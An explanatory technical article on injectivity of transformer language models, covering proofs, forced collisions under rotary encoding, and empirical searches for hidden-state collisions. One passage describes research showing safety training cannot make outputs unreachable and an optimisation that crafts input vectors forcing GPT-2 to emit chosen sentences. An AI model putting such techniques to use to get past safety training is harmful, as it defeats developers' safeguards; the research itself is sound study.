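# Injectivity of transformer language models and exact recovery of prompts from activations

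## What does it mean to say that a language model is injective?

A language model computes which words are likely to follow a piece of text, called the prompt. To do this, it represents the prompt as long lists of numbers. The model is injective if two different prompts never produce the same numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that almost every model of the standard design has this property. Many researchers had assumed that such models discard part of their input.

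It is easy to read too much into the result. "The model" can mean several different functions, and only some of them are injective.

### From text to hidden states

Before the model computes anything, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The open model Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, and its maximum length is called the context length.

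The standard design is the decoder-only transformer. It has a table that stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding, and in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it contains 768 numbers. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt and, in the version that Nikolaou and colleagues analyse, adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The result is one vector per position.

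These vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information between positions by computing, at each position, a weighted average of vectors derived from several positions. The other part, a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Each part computes an update, which the model adds to the vector at that position. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that position.

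Attention in these models is causal, which means that the average at a position covers only that position and the earlier ones. In the prompt "The cat sat", the hidden state at "The" cannot depend on "cat", while the state at "sat" can depend on all three words. A layer's per-position states are the hidden states at every position, which here are three vectors. Its last-token state is the vector at the final position, here "sat". The model computes the probabilities for the next token only from the last-token state of the final layer.

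### Injective, surjective, invertible

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and maps a to 0.2, b to 1.5 and c to −0.7. This map is injective because no two tokens share a number. If c also mapped to 1.5, nobody could tell from that number whether the token was b or c. This is called a collision, and a single collision makes a map non-injective.

A map is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. The toy map is not surjective onto the number line, because its three tokens give at most three values, and none of them is 1.0. A real model's map is not surjective onto the space of all vectors either, because the model has only finitely many prompts.

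Mathematicians usually call a map invertible when it is both injective and surjective, and Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) use the word that way in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. The title of the injectivity paper uses the word in a weaker sense. In their appendix, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a left inverse, a procedure that takes a state the model has produced and returns the prompt that produced it. For the toy model, the left inverse is a table with three rows: 0.2 gives a, 1.5 gives b, −0.7 gives c. The table needs no entry for 1.0 because the model never produces that value. Similarly, an invented vector, or a hidden state that a researcher has edited, will in general not correspond to any prompt.

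Knowing that a left inverse exists does not give a practical way to compute it. A lookup table of every three-token prompt for Mistral-7B would have about 33 trillion rows. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, avoids the table by recovering the prompt one token at a time from the per-position states.

### Why transformers seemed to lose information

Most individual parts of a transformer send some different inputs to the same output. Attention averages, and the average of 1 and 5 is the same as the average of 2 and 4. Many models also apply a function called GELU to each number inside the multi-layer perceptron. As its input decreases from zero, GELU's output falls to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero, so two different inputs produce each value between about −0.17 and 0.

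Layer normalization is the clearest case. Transformers apply it to a vector before each attention step and each perceptron step, to keep the numbers in a steady range. For a vector x with mean μ and variance σ², it computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Set γ to one and β to zero and try the vector (1, 2, 3). Its mean is 2 and its variance is 2/3, so the output is about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The vector (11, 12, 13) has mean 12, the same distances from the mean and the same variance. Its output is exactly the same. Adding a constant to every entry leaves no trace after layer normalization. Multiplying every entry leaves almost none: with ε at 0.00001, the last entry of the output is 1.224736 for (1, 2, 3) and 1.224743 for (2, 4, 6).

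The whole model can still be injective, partly because of the residual stream. The model uses the normalized vector only to compute an update, which it adds to the original vector. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) therefore receive the same update and remain 10 apart in every entry.

Two different vectors can still collide despite the residual stream, though, because a layer's update can cancel the difference between them. Suppose that a layer subtracts k times the normalized vector from its input. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) normalize to (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and (1.22, 0, −1.22). If k is √(2/3), about 0.8165, the layer maps both to (2, 2, 2), ignoring the tiny ε used in normalization.

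When k is 0.8, the two vectors map to different outputs, (1.98, 2, 2.02) and (2.02, 2, 1.98). Other pairs, whose entries spread slightly less around the mean, do collide at 0.8. If every vector is a possible input, some pair collides for every positive k. But if (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) represent the only two prompts, they collide at exactly one value of k, and a k drawn at random from a continuous range will miss that value with probability one.

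Real models resemble the two-prompt case because they have a finite, though enormous, number of prompts and their training starts from random parameters. A part that merges some vectors therefore need not merge any two that actual prompts produce. The toy example does not prove this for a whole transformer, whose parameters change during training; the next section gives that argument. The example does show that having non-injective parts does not establish that prompts collide. It also shows that two prompts can produce distinct vectors that are very close together, which matters once a computer rounds the numbers.

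### Four maps

Someone who calls a language model injective could have any of four functions in mind.

| Input | Output | Injective? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last-token state | Almost surely |
| Prompt | Per-position states of one layer | Almost surely |
| Any sequence of vectors | Output vectors | Not in general |
| Prompt | Generated text | No |

"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draw of the model's initial parameters.

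The claim about the last-token state is the stronger of the two positive claims, because a single vector must distinguish all prompts of every length. The per-position states include the last-token state, so if two prompts have different last-token states, their per-position states differ too. The converse fails before the first layer, where the vector at the last position encodes only the last token and its position. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" have the same last vector there, although their vectors at the middle position differ. That difference can reach the last position only through attention. A few months earlier, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had proved that the per-position states are almost surely injective at each layer, but only for an untrained model with randomly drawn parameters.

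Different prompts can produce the same text, so the mapping from prompts to generated text isn't injective. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "In which city is the Louvre?" can both get the answer "Paris". Some overlap is unavoidable, because Mistral-7B has more than a billion two-token prompts but only 32,000 possible one-token answers. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but only the token it picks appears in the text. Even the full set of probabilities could in principle be the same for two different states, since the model applies layer normalization again before computing them.

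Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts that produce the same next token also produce the same last-token state. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, but no two last-token states were identical in any of the three models. So an identical answer is no evidence of a collision, and injectivity doesn't help someone who sees only the answer recover the prompt.

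The remaining map takes any sequence of vectors as input, whether or not they are token embeddings. This map can fail to be injective because its input can have more dimensions than its output. In GPT-2 Small, a sequence of two input vectors has 1,536 dimensions, while the last output vector has 768. By a standard theorem of topology, no continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one is injective. A transformer can therefore be injective on prompts even though it is not injective on arbitrary sequences of vectors.

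### Surjectivity of the continuous map

Jiang and Haghtalab studied this map from vectors to vectors. They asked whether safety training can make some outputs unreachable, and found that for this map it cannot. They proved that the map from x to x + f(LN(x)) is surjective for any continuous function f. Each step of a standard transformer layer has this form, and a composition of surjective maps is surjective, so the whole stack of layers is too.

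The proof shows that for every target y there is an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). Layer normalization only returns vectors of limited length, so the length of f(LN(x)) is also limited, to at most some number M. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 around the origin into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required x. There may be more than one such x. In the example above, subtracting 0.8 times the normalized vector reaches every vector, and reaches some of them from more than one starting vector.

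Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for such inputs in GPT-2. For each of 45 target sentences (20 from 2025 New York Times articles and 25 made of random words), they adjusted the input vectors step by step until the model's outputs decoded to the target. They succeeded every time, taking about ten seconds per token. However, users can't enter these vectors through a chat window, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover attacks through prompts.

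They also proved that surjectivity fails once the model feeds its own output vector back in as the next input. All the layers together can move a vector by at most some fixed distance, so the second output must lie within that distance of the first, and the model cannot produce pairs of outputs that are farther apart.

The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. When the input can be any vector, the model can produce every output vector, often from several different inputs. Prompts supply only a finite set of inputs, and the model almost surely maps each one to a different vector, so they reach only finitely many of the possible outputs.

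### The claim of October 2025

In a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one over the random draw of a decoder-only transformer's initial parameters, no two different prompts within the context length have the same last-token state after the final layer. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context length and at least one attention head (one of the parallel copies of the attention step) in each layer. All the model's parts must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own power series, as GELU does. The initial parameters can come from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and the model can be trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The paper also reported billions of comparisons in real models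 without a collision, and exact recovery of prompts with SipIt. The theorem rules out exact equality between states computed with real numbers, but it sets no minimum distance between them.

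## Why do different prompts almost surely get different hidden states?

To prove their theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts, vary the model's parameters, and ask which parameter values give both prompts the same last-token state. If the set of those values has zero volume in parameter space, then randomly drawn parameters give the two prompts different states with probability one. Showing that this remains true after training requires a separate argument.

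### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter w and two tokens, a and b, whose embeddings are the numbers 1 and 2. The model multiplies the embedding by w and applies GELU, so the state is GELU(w) for a and GELU(2w) for b. The squared distance between the two states is

h(w) = (GELU(2w) − GELU(w))²

The two tokens' states collide at w = 0, where both are 0, and at about w = −0.51, where the dip in GELU's curve makes both about −0.156. They differ for every other w, so a w drawn from a Gaussian distribution has probability zero of causing a collision.

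ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU in place of GELU, both states are 0 for every negative w, so they collide with probability 1/2 when w is drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0.

GELU is real-analytic, but ReLU isn't. A real-analytic function equals its own power series near every point. If it is zero on an interval, however short, all its derivatives are zero there, so its power series around the interval's endpoint is zero, and the function is also zero slightly past that endpoint. Repeating this step shows that the function is zero on the whole line. ReLU can be zero for all negative inputs without being zero everywhere because it has a kink at 0. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere has only isolated zeros, which have total length zero.

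The same holds with more parameters. A real-analytic function of p variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no p-dimensional volume, which mathematicians call a null set or a set of measure zero. With two parameters, for example, the zeros usually form curves, and a curve has no area. The proof uses this fact throughout, because finding a single parameter setting at which the two states differ is enough to show that they differ at all settings outside a null set.

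### A transformer is analytic in its parameters

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero, so Nikolaou and colleagues can check the parts of a transformer one at a time. Looking up an embedding selects a row from a table of parameters, and multiplying matrices gives polynomials. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one, divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Layer normalization also divides by a number that is never zero, because of its constant ε.

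Programmers usually implement the causal mask by adding −∞ to the attention scores of later positions, but a power series can't take −∞ as an input. The paper's version instead multiplies the exponentials by 0 or 1, which gives the same attention weights. The denominator stays positive because every position attends at least to itself.

So for two fixed prompts s and t, with last-token states r(s; θ) and r(t; θ), the squared distance

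h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

is an analytic function of the full list of parameters θ. What remains is to find one θ where it isn't zero.

### A setting that separates the pair

If the two prompts end in different tokens, it is easy to find parameters that give them different last-token states. Setting all the parameters inside the layers to zero makes each layer add nothing to the residual stream, so the last-token state is the embedding of the last token plus the vector for its position. The states then differ if the position vectors are zero and the two last tokens have different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, we can keep the layer parameters at zero, set all the embeddings to zero, and give the two final positions different position vectors. This second method requires position vectors, which many current models don't have.

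Pairs like "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" are harder because they have the same length and the same last token, so the difference has to reach the last position through attention. Nikolaou and colleagues keep a single attention head active in the first layer and set everything else in the layers to zero. The head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The attention score depends on how well the query at the last position matches the key at an earlier one, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values.

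They choose three perpendicular vectors, e, p and q. The embeddings of "cat" and "sat" are both e, and "dog" gets the zero vector. Position 2, where the prompts differ, has the position vector p, and the last position has q. The head's keys pick up p, so the last position puts nearly all of its attention on position 2. The values pick up e, which is present there for "cat" and absent for "dog". The outputs therefore differ. (The entries of each vector sum to zero, so layer normalization only rescales them. Three such vectors need at least four dimensions, far fewer than real models have.)

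By the paper's bound, the head separates the two prompts once it puts more than about 74% of its attention on the right position. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an attention score of 9.1 at that position and 0 at every other puts 90% of the attention there.

The recipe as printed has a small gap. For the prompts "The cat sat" and "The sat sat", it gives "sat" the embedding e, so both prompts have e at position 2 and the head cannot distinguish them. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this, because then only "sat" gets e and "cat" gets the zero vector.

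The proof works even though nobody would train a model with such parameters, because one nonzero value of h is enough to show that the parameter settings where this pair of prompts collides form a null set. The proof can use a different setting for another pair.

A null set need not be empty, though, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that anyone can build a collision by hand. If one token's embedding is copied into another token's row, any two prompts that differ only in which of those two tokens they use get identical states. In GPT-2 Small, this requires 768 exact equalities at once. One can also make two position vectors equal and tune the other weights to suppress the remaining position signals.

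### All pairs at once

With Mistral-7B's vocabulary, there are about 10^4505 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and about 10^9010 pairs of them. The probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs. That sum is zero because there are finitely many pairs and each has probability zero of colliding.

One should expect a map from a finite set into a continuous space to be injective by default. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that there are finitely many prompts, while the hidden states lie in a continuous space. If each prompt were simply assigned its own random Gaussian vector, then with probability one no two prompts would share a vector, even if each vector had only one entry.

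Unlike independent random draws, a transformer's hidden states all depend on the same parameters, and this shared structure could force two prompts to have equal states whatever the parameters are. For example, a model that averages its token embeddings and ignores their order gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same state for every choice of embeddings. The essential part of the proof is therefore to show that each pair of different prompts has a parameter setting that gives them different states, which rules out forced collisions of this kind in a transformer.

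Von Strauss frames the result as a choice between two possibilities at each layer. Either the map from prompts to last-token states is injective at no parameter setting, or it is injective at all settings outside a null set. In the second case the injective settings are also open and dense, meaning that a small enough change to an injective model leaves it injective, and every non-injective model has injective ones arbitrarily close by.

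*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed earlier that if two prompts differ at some position, their hidden states at that position almost surely differ in an untrained model. Prompts of different lengths are easy to tell apart because they produce different numbers of vectors. As Nikolaou and colleagues note, the result leaves open whether the last-token states differ when both prompts end in the same token.

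### Why training doesn't undo it

After training, a model's parameters are no longer a random draw. Training could in principle map a whole region of starting values into the collision set, even though that set has zero volume.

A step of gradient descent could destroy injectivity. For example, if a model has one parameter θ and the loss is aθ²/2, where a is a positive constant, then the gradient is aθ, and one step with step size η turns θ into (1 − ηa)θ. If η = 1/a, every starting value lands on 0. If two prompts collide at θ = 0, as they did at w = 0 in the GELU model, then a model that was almost surely injective before the step is certainly not injective after it. When a = 2, this happens at a step size of 0.5, so the theorem's requirement that step sizes be between 0 and 1 isn't enough alone to prevent it.

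Any other step size is harmless in this example, because it stretches or shrinks the line without crushing it to a point. In many dimensions, the Jacobian determinant of the update measures the same thing: how much the update stretches or shrinks a small volume around θ. For gradient descent on a loss L it is

det(I − η∇²L(θ))

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the one-parameter example this is 1 − ηa, which at η = 1/a is zero for every θ.

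The usual training loss for a transformer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. This loss is analytic in the parameters, so the determinant is too. By the same fact as before, the determinant is either zero everywhere or zero only on a null set, so finding one point where it is nonzero proves that it is zero only on a null set.

Nikolaou and colleagues compute it at the point where every parameter is zero. There, second-order changes in the loss come only from moving two groups of parameters together: the matrix that turns the final state into scores for the vocabulary, and the bias β of the last layer normalization. The determinant comes out as

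(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the number of entries in a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every η between 0 and 1. The theorem's condition on step sizes comes from this calculation and has nothing to do with whether such steps train a model well.

One lemma used to derive this formula is false as stated. It implies that f(x, y) = xy has a mixed second derivative of 0 at the origin, but the correct value is 1. The formula still holds because the terms that the lemma wrongly omits contain either the normalized final state or the gain γ of the last normalization, and both are zero at the chosen point.

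Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the update is locally a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which takes null sets to null sets in both directions. Countably many local patches cover this part of the parameter space, so the parameters in it that one step sends into the collision set form a countable union of null sets, which is itself null. Adding the null set where the determinant vanishes still gives a null set. After the step, the parameters again have a density, so they have probability zero of lying in any given null set, and the same argument applies to the next step. This holds whichever training examples each step uses, even if an adversary picks them.

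This works for any finite number of steps, but not in the limit. Gradient descent on the loss aθ²/2 with step size 1/(2a) halves θ at each step. After 100 steps θ is about 10⁻³⁰ of its starting value but not zero, while in the limit it reaches 0 from every starting value. Weight decay has a similar effect in real training because it shrinks every parameter a little at each step. If two tokens never occur in the training data and the model has a separate output matrix, their embeddings keep getting closer but never become equal in exact arithmetic, though rounding on a real computer might make them equal.

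### Other optimizers

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. These optimizers rescale each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. So von Strauss allows any update rule that computes the next parameters from the current ones and some outside randomness, such as the choice of training examples or added noise. The rule must be non-singular, meaning that the set of parameters it maps into any null set is itself null. If the initial parameters have a density, every update is non-singular and no collision is forced, then with probability one the model stays injective at every layer and after every step, up to any fixed number of steps.

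Von Strauss's theorem is more general than that of Nikolaou and colleagues, but it also assumes more. For gradient descent, von Strauss assumes that the determinant is nonzero almost everywhere, which the calculation at zero establishes for transformers. For Adam, von Strauss suggests treating the running averages as additional variables and claims, without a calculation, that the enlarged update "typically" has a nonzero determinant. Another problem is that Adam's running averages normally begin at exactly zero, so the parameters and averages together don't have a density.

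Some common practices fall outside the theorem. von Strauss excludes clipping, projection and low-precision updates:

- Clipping the weights to the range from −1 to 1 moves every larger value to exactly 1, so a single point gets positive probability.
- Projection forces parameters to satisfy an equation. Rescaling a weight vector to length one, for instance, puts it on a sphere, and a sphere's surface has no volume.
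- Low-precision updates round the parameters to a finite grid.

Gradient clipping, which most developers of large models use, is also on the list, although it looks much less dangerous. On the loss aθ²/2, a clipped step shifts θ by a fixed amount, which doesn't collapse a range of values to a single point.

The theorem gives no guarantee under these practices, but they don't necessarily cause collisions. Clipping may concentrate the weights on a set of zero volume, yet for injectivity to fail, that set would also have to overlap substantially with the collision set.

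### Do real models satisfy the assumptions?

Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed the activation functions of 18 model families, including Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them are real-analytic, so they conclude that the theorem applies directly to these models. Many of the models use SwiGLU instead of GELU. SwiGLU multiplies one linear function of the input by SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of another, and the result is analytic because the denominator is never zero.

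That conclusion doesn't follow from the activation function alone, which is only one of the assumptions. Seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores many small perceptrons and sends each vector only to the few with the highest scores. A tiny change in the parameters can change which perceptrons are selected and make the output jump, so the model isn't analytic even though its activation function is.

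At initialization this turns out not to matter, and neither does ReLU. Each part of a layer ends by multiplying some vector u by an output matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream x. Two prompts s and t collide after that step only if

W(u_t − u_s) = x_s − x_t

If x_s and x_t were different beforehand, the matrices W that satisfy this equation form a null set (possibly empty), so a random W is almost surely not one of them. So once the last-token states of two prompts differ, they almost surely continue to differ through all later layers, with any activation function and any routing. If the prompts end in the same token, the first attention step has to create the difference, and it contains neither ReLU nor a router. The training step of the proof is still missing for models with ReLU or routers. Von Strauss suggests that a theory of piecewise functions could handle ReLU, but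 doesn't develop one.

The theorem assumes separate matrices for looking up embeddings and for turning the final state into vocabulary scores, but GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Nikolaou and colleagues mention "tying" as a possible source of collisions without saying which kind. Tying two tokens' embeddings to each other would force a collision. GPT-2's weight tying doesn't force one, because the separating settings never involve the output matrix and the determinant at zero has the same value when the matrix is shared.

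The usual way of initializing models doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that the parameters have a density on the full parameter space. Developers draw the weight matrices at random, but they usually start all the biases at exactly 0 and all the normalization gains at exactly 1. The initial parameters therefore lie on a slice of the parameter space that has no volume, and in principle the whole slice could lie inside the collision set.

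A freshly initialized model is still almost surely injective under the usual scheme, which fixes the biases at 0 and the gains at 1. The variables are then only the weight matrices, embeddings and position vectors. The distance between two states is still analytic in these, and all the separating settings described above work with biases of 0 and gains of 1.

After training, the volume argument no longer applies, because a smooth update can't turn a slice into something with full volume. Injectivity can still be proved by treating the step sizes as variables too. After any fixed number of steps, the distance between the two states is an analytic function of the random initial weights and the step sizes. If every step size is zero, the model stays at its initialization, where the distance is known to be nonzero for some weights. So the distance is zero only on a null set, and for almost every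 choice of step sizes, the trained model is almost surely injective. A particular step size could still be an exception, such as 1/a for the loss aθ²/2, but there's no reason to expect a developer to choose one by accident.

### Repeated tokens

The proof's assumption about position encoding is the one that fails for most recent models. Nikolaou and colleagues define their transformer with learned absolute positions, which are trainable vectors added to the embeddings, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral and most other recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the position, so that the attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. It leaves the values unchanged and adds nothing to the residual stream. The survey of 18 families lists such models, but the proof doesn't cover rotary encoding, and the parameter setting it uses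 to separate prompts of different lengths needs position vectors.

For some prompts, no other setting can replace it. If a rotary model receives the prompts "a", "a a" and "a a a" without the special start token that many tokenizers add, every position holds the same vector before the first layer, the embedding of "a". Every position therefore has the same value vector v. Attention takes a weighted average of these value vectors. The rotation can change the weights, but softmax always makes them sum to one, so the result is always v. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.3v + 0.7v = v.

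So attention adds the same update at every position as it does for the single token "a". The perceptron processes each position separately, so its output is also the same at every position. After the first layer, all positions in all three prompts again hold the same vector, and the argument repeats for every later layer. The three prompts therefore have identical last-token states at every layer, for every choice of parameters. The model's next-token prediction is also the same after each prompt, so it can't depend on how often the token has occurred.

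This is a forced collision, like "dog bites man" in the averaging model. On the set of all prompts up to a given length, a rotary model without a start token is never injective, regardless of random initialization or training. This is consistent with von Strauss's dichotomy, which guarantees injectivity only if at least one injective setting exists. The theorem about per-position states also still holds, because "a" gives one vector and "a a" gives two.

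Fortunately, repetitions of a single token are the only forced collisions in such a model. To see why, use a head whose scores depend only on distance. A position i steps back gets the score f(i) = A cos(i + φ), where the parameters determine A and φ freely, and the head's values record which token is there. The head's output then shows what share of the attention each token receives:

share of token u = (sum of e^f(i) over the positions where u occurs) / (sum of e^f(i) over all positions)

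Suppose that two prompts give every token the same share for all A and φ. After multiplying out the denominators, both sides are sums of terms of the form e^(f(i) + f(j)), and they can be equal for all A and φ only if the terms match one by one. The terms with i = j match only if the prompts, lined up at their ends, have the same tokens for the whole length of the shorter one. Prompts of equal length are therefore identical. If one prompt is longer, other terms pair a position inside the shorter prompt with a position in the longer one that comes before the shorter one starts. These terms match only if the tokens at the two positions are the same, so both prompts must consist of a single repeated token.

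Every other pair therefore has a separating setting, and the rest of the proof carries over, since the rotation angles are constants and don't affect the determinant at zero. Adding a start token also removes the exception. If all the scores are equal, the start token gets half of the last position's attention in "start a" and a third in "start a a", so the averages differ whenever the start token and a have different values. A variant of softmax whose weights sum to less than one can have the same effect, because the total weight depends on the number of tokens.

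## What have searches for collisions in real models found?

The proof doesn't cover everything developers do to real models, and it sets no minimum distance between hidden states. Nikolaou et al. and von Strauss therefore each ran about 100,000 texts through trained models and compared the last-token states directly. Neither search found a collision, except when von Strauss rounded the states to 4 bits.

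### Five billion pairs

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from a mixture of four datasets: English Wikipedia, the web-page collection C4, a broad text collection called The Pile, and Python code from GitHub. This gives 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion, pairs. For each pair they measured the Euclidean distance between the two last-token states, and they set the threshold for a collision at 10⁻⁶. They found no collisions in three sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, or four other models. For those four, the smallest distances were:

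| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The smallest distance, 0.001, is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, as they do in GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

In their code, Nikolaou and colleagues actually used a looser criterion than 10⁻⁶, counting two states as equal if every entry agrees to within about one part in 100,000. For vectors with 4,096 entries of about 1, that allows a distance of up to 0.0006. A relative tolerance makes more sense here than a fixed one, because storing such a vector as 32-bit numbers can move it by about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding alone could make a true collision miss the fixed threshold. No pair met either criterion.

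The paper's final-layer values are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives a minimum of 1.274 for Llama-3.1-8B, twice the value in the table, and it describes a pair of prompts only 1.146 apart in Mistral-7B, closer than the table's minimum. These values can't all come from the same set of prompts, but the discrepancies are far too small to affect the conclusion.

The closest pairs were nearly identical texts, mostly snippets of Python code. One of the closest pairs for Llama-3.1-8B differed only by a few extra newlines at the end of a settings file. Prompts that merely lead to the same next token were not especially close. In the test with the "quick brown fox" sentence, the smallest final-layer distance in Mistral-7B was 3.494, compared with 1.274 for ordinary prompts. However, the test's 10,000 prompts form only 50 million pairs, so there were fewer chances of finding a close one.

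They also varied the prompt length up to about 500 tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. The smallest distance rose quickly for short prompts and then levelled off.

### Every possible next token

A random sample can easily miss the closest pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the closest last-token states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They report more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, again with no collision.

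The figure of 343 billion is right only for Gemma. Its vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so each prompt has 262,144 one-token continuations, which form 34.4 billion pairs, or 343.6 billion across ten prompts. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which gives 1.26 billion pairs per prompt and 12.6 billion in total. Comparing continuations of different prompts as well would raise GPT-2's total to about 126 billion, still well short of 343 billion.

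For Gemma, comparisons across prompts would have brought the total to 3.4 trillion, more than the stated count, so Nikolaou and colleagues must have compared only continuations of the same prompt, which always end in different tokens. Such pairs are the easy case, as in the proof, because no attention head has to carry the difference to the last position. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 Small, they appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between continuations of a prompt averaged 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last.

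Two nearly identical prompts, such as the settings file with and without its extra newlines, would be harder to separate if the same token were appended to both. None of the 343 billion pairs are of this kind.

The exhaustive test is more informative about tokens that natural text doesn't contain. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) proved that training with weight decay can pull the output vectors of tokens absent from the data towards each other. They found signs of this in Gemma 3, which has 99 tokens reserved for later use and shares one matrix between input embeddings and output vectors. The exhaustive test appended every token in the vocabulary, including these 99, and Gemma-3-1B still gave each of them a distinct state.

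### Distances relative to the size of the states

The final-layer distance is 9.02 in Phi-4-mini and 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B, but this doesn't mean that Phi-4-mini separates prompts better, because the distance also depends on the scale of a model's states. Multiplying all of a model's final states by ten would make the distances ten times larger, but the last layer normalization would remove the factor and leave the predictions almost unchanged. Von Strauss therefore also reports each distance divided by the mean norm (the average length of the state vectors) at that layer.

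He took 100,000 texts from film reviews and C4, cut them to a fixed number of tokens and removed duplicates. He ran them through Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. The models used a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. He counted two states as a collision if all their bits were identical, and he found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some pairs of states were within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but practically none were within 0.0001.

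The margin of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. Because a single unusual pair can determine this minimum, Von Strauss instead uses the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour. With 100,000 prompts, several hundred could have a neighbour at distance zero without changing this number. It describes how close the closer pairs typically are, and only the separate bit-by-bit check can detect collisions.

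His second measure, the co-Lipschitz constant, is the smallest movement of the state per changed token:

α = min ‖r(s) − r(t)‖ / (number of positions at which s and t differ)

Here r(s) and r(t) are the last-token states of two prompts of equal length, and the minimum is over all such pairs. For "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" the denominator is 1. Von Strauss estimates α for each layer from 50,000 random pairs of prompts, again using the 1st percentile of their ratios.

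Both measures grow with depth in every model he tested, and so does the mean norm. After he divided by the norm, both measures stayed roughly level across layers. This suggests that much of the growth in the table above comes from the states getting longer as successive layers add their updates. The normalized values were similar for models of different sizes within a family, and generally higher for Llama than for Qwen.

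Von Strauss also compared prompts of seven lengths between 16 and 512 tokens. The normalized margin hardly changed, but the co-Lipschitz constant fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. He concludes that changing a token moves the state less in a long prompt.

That may be true, but the measurement doesn't establish it. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens makes the denominator about 32 times larger. If the states of unrelated texts stay about equally far apart, the ratio falls about 32-fold, however much changing one token moves the state. A direct test would change a single token in each prompt and measure how far the state moves.

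Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured it at regular intervals. The normalized margin stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04 and the normalized co-Lipschitz constant at about 0.002 ± 0.0003. Both were already in this range at random initialization, so in this model the separation between prompts existed before training. Training didn't remove it, which fits the theorem, though this was one run of one small model.

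### What a search can miss

No search of this size can prove injectivity, as von Strauss acknowledges. Five billion pairs are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^9010 possible pairs of 1,000-token prompts in Mistral-7B's vocabulary. If one pair in ten billion collided, there would be about 10^9000 collisions, but a search through five billion pairs would more likely than not find none.

A good hash function would pass the same test. A 64-bit hash function turns a text of any length into one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ short strings of bits. Mistral-7B's vocabulary allows about 3.4 × 10²² prompts of five tokens, so a great many of those prompts must share an output. But the chance of finding a collision among 5 billion random pairs is only about 1 in 3.7 billion.

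Measuring distances doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we use each 64-bit output to seed a random number generator that produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. Vectors from different seeds will be far apart, so the search will find a large minimum distance, even though prompts with the same seed still collide.

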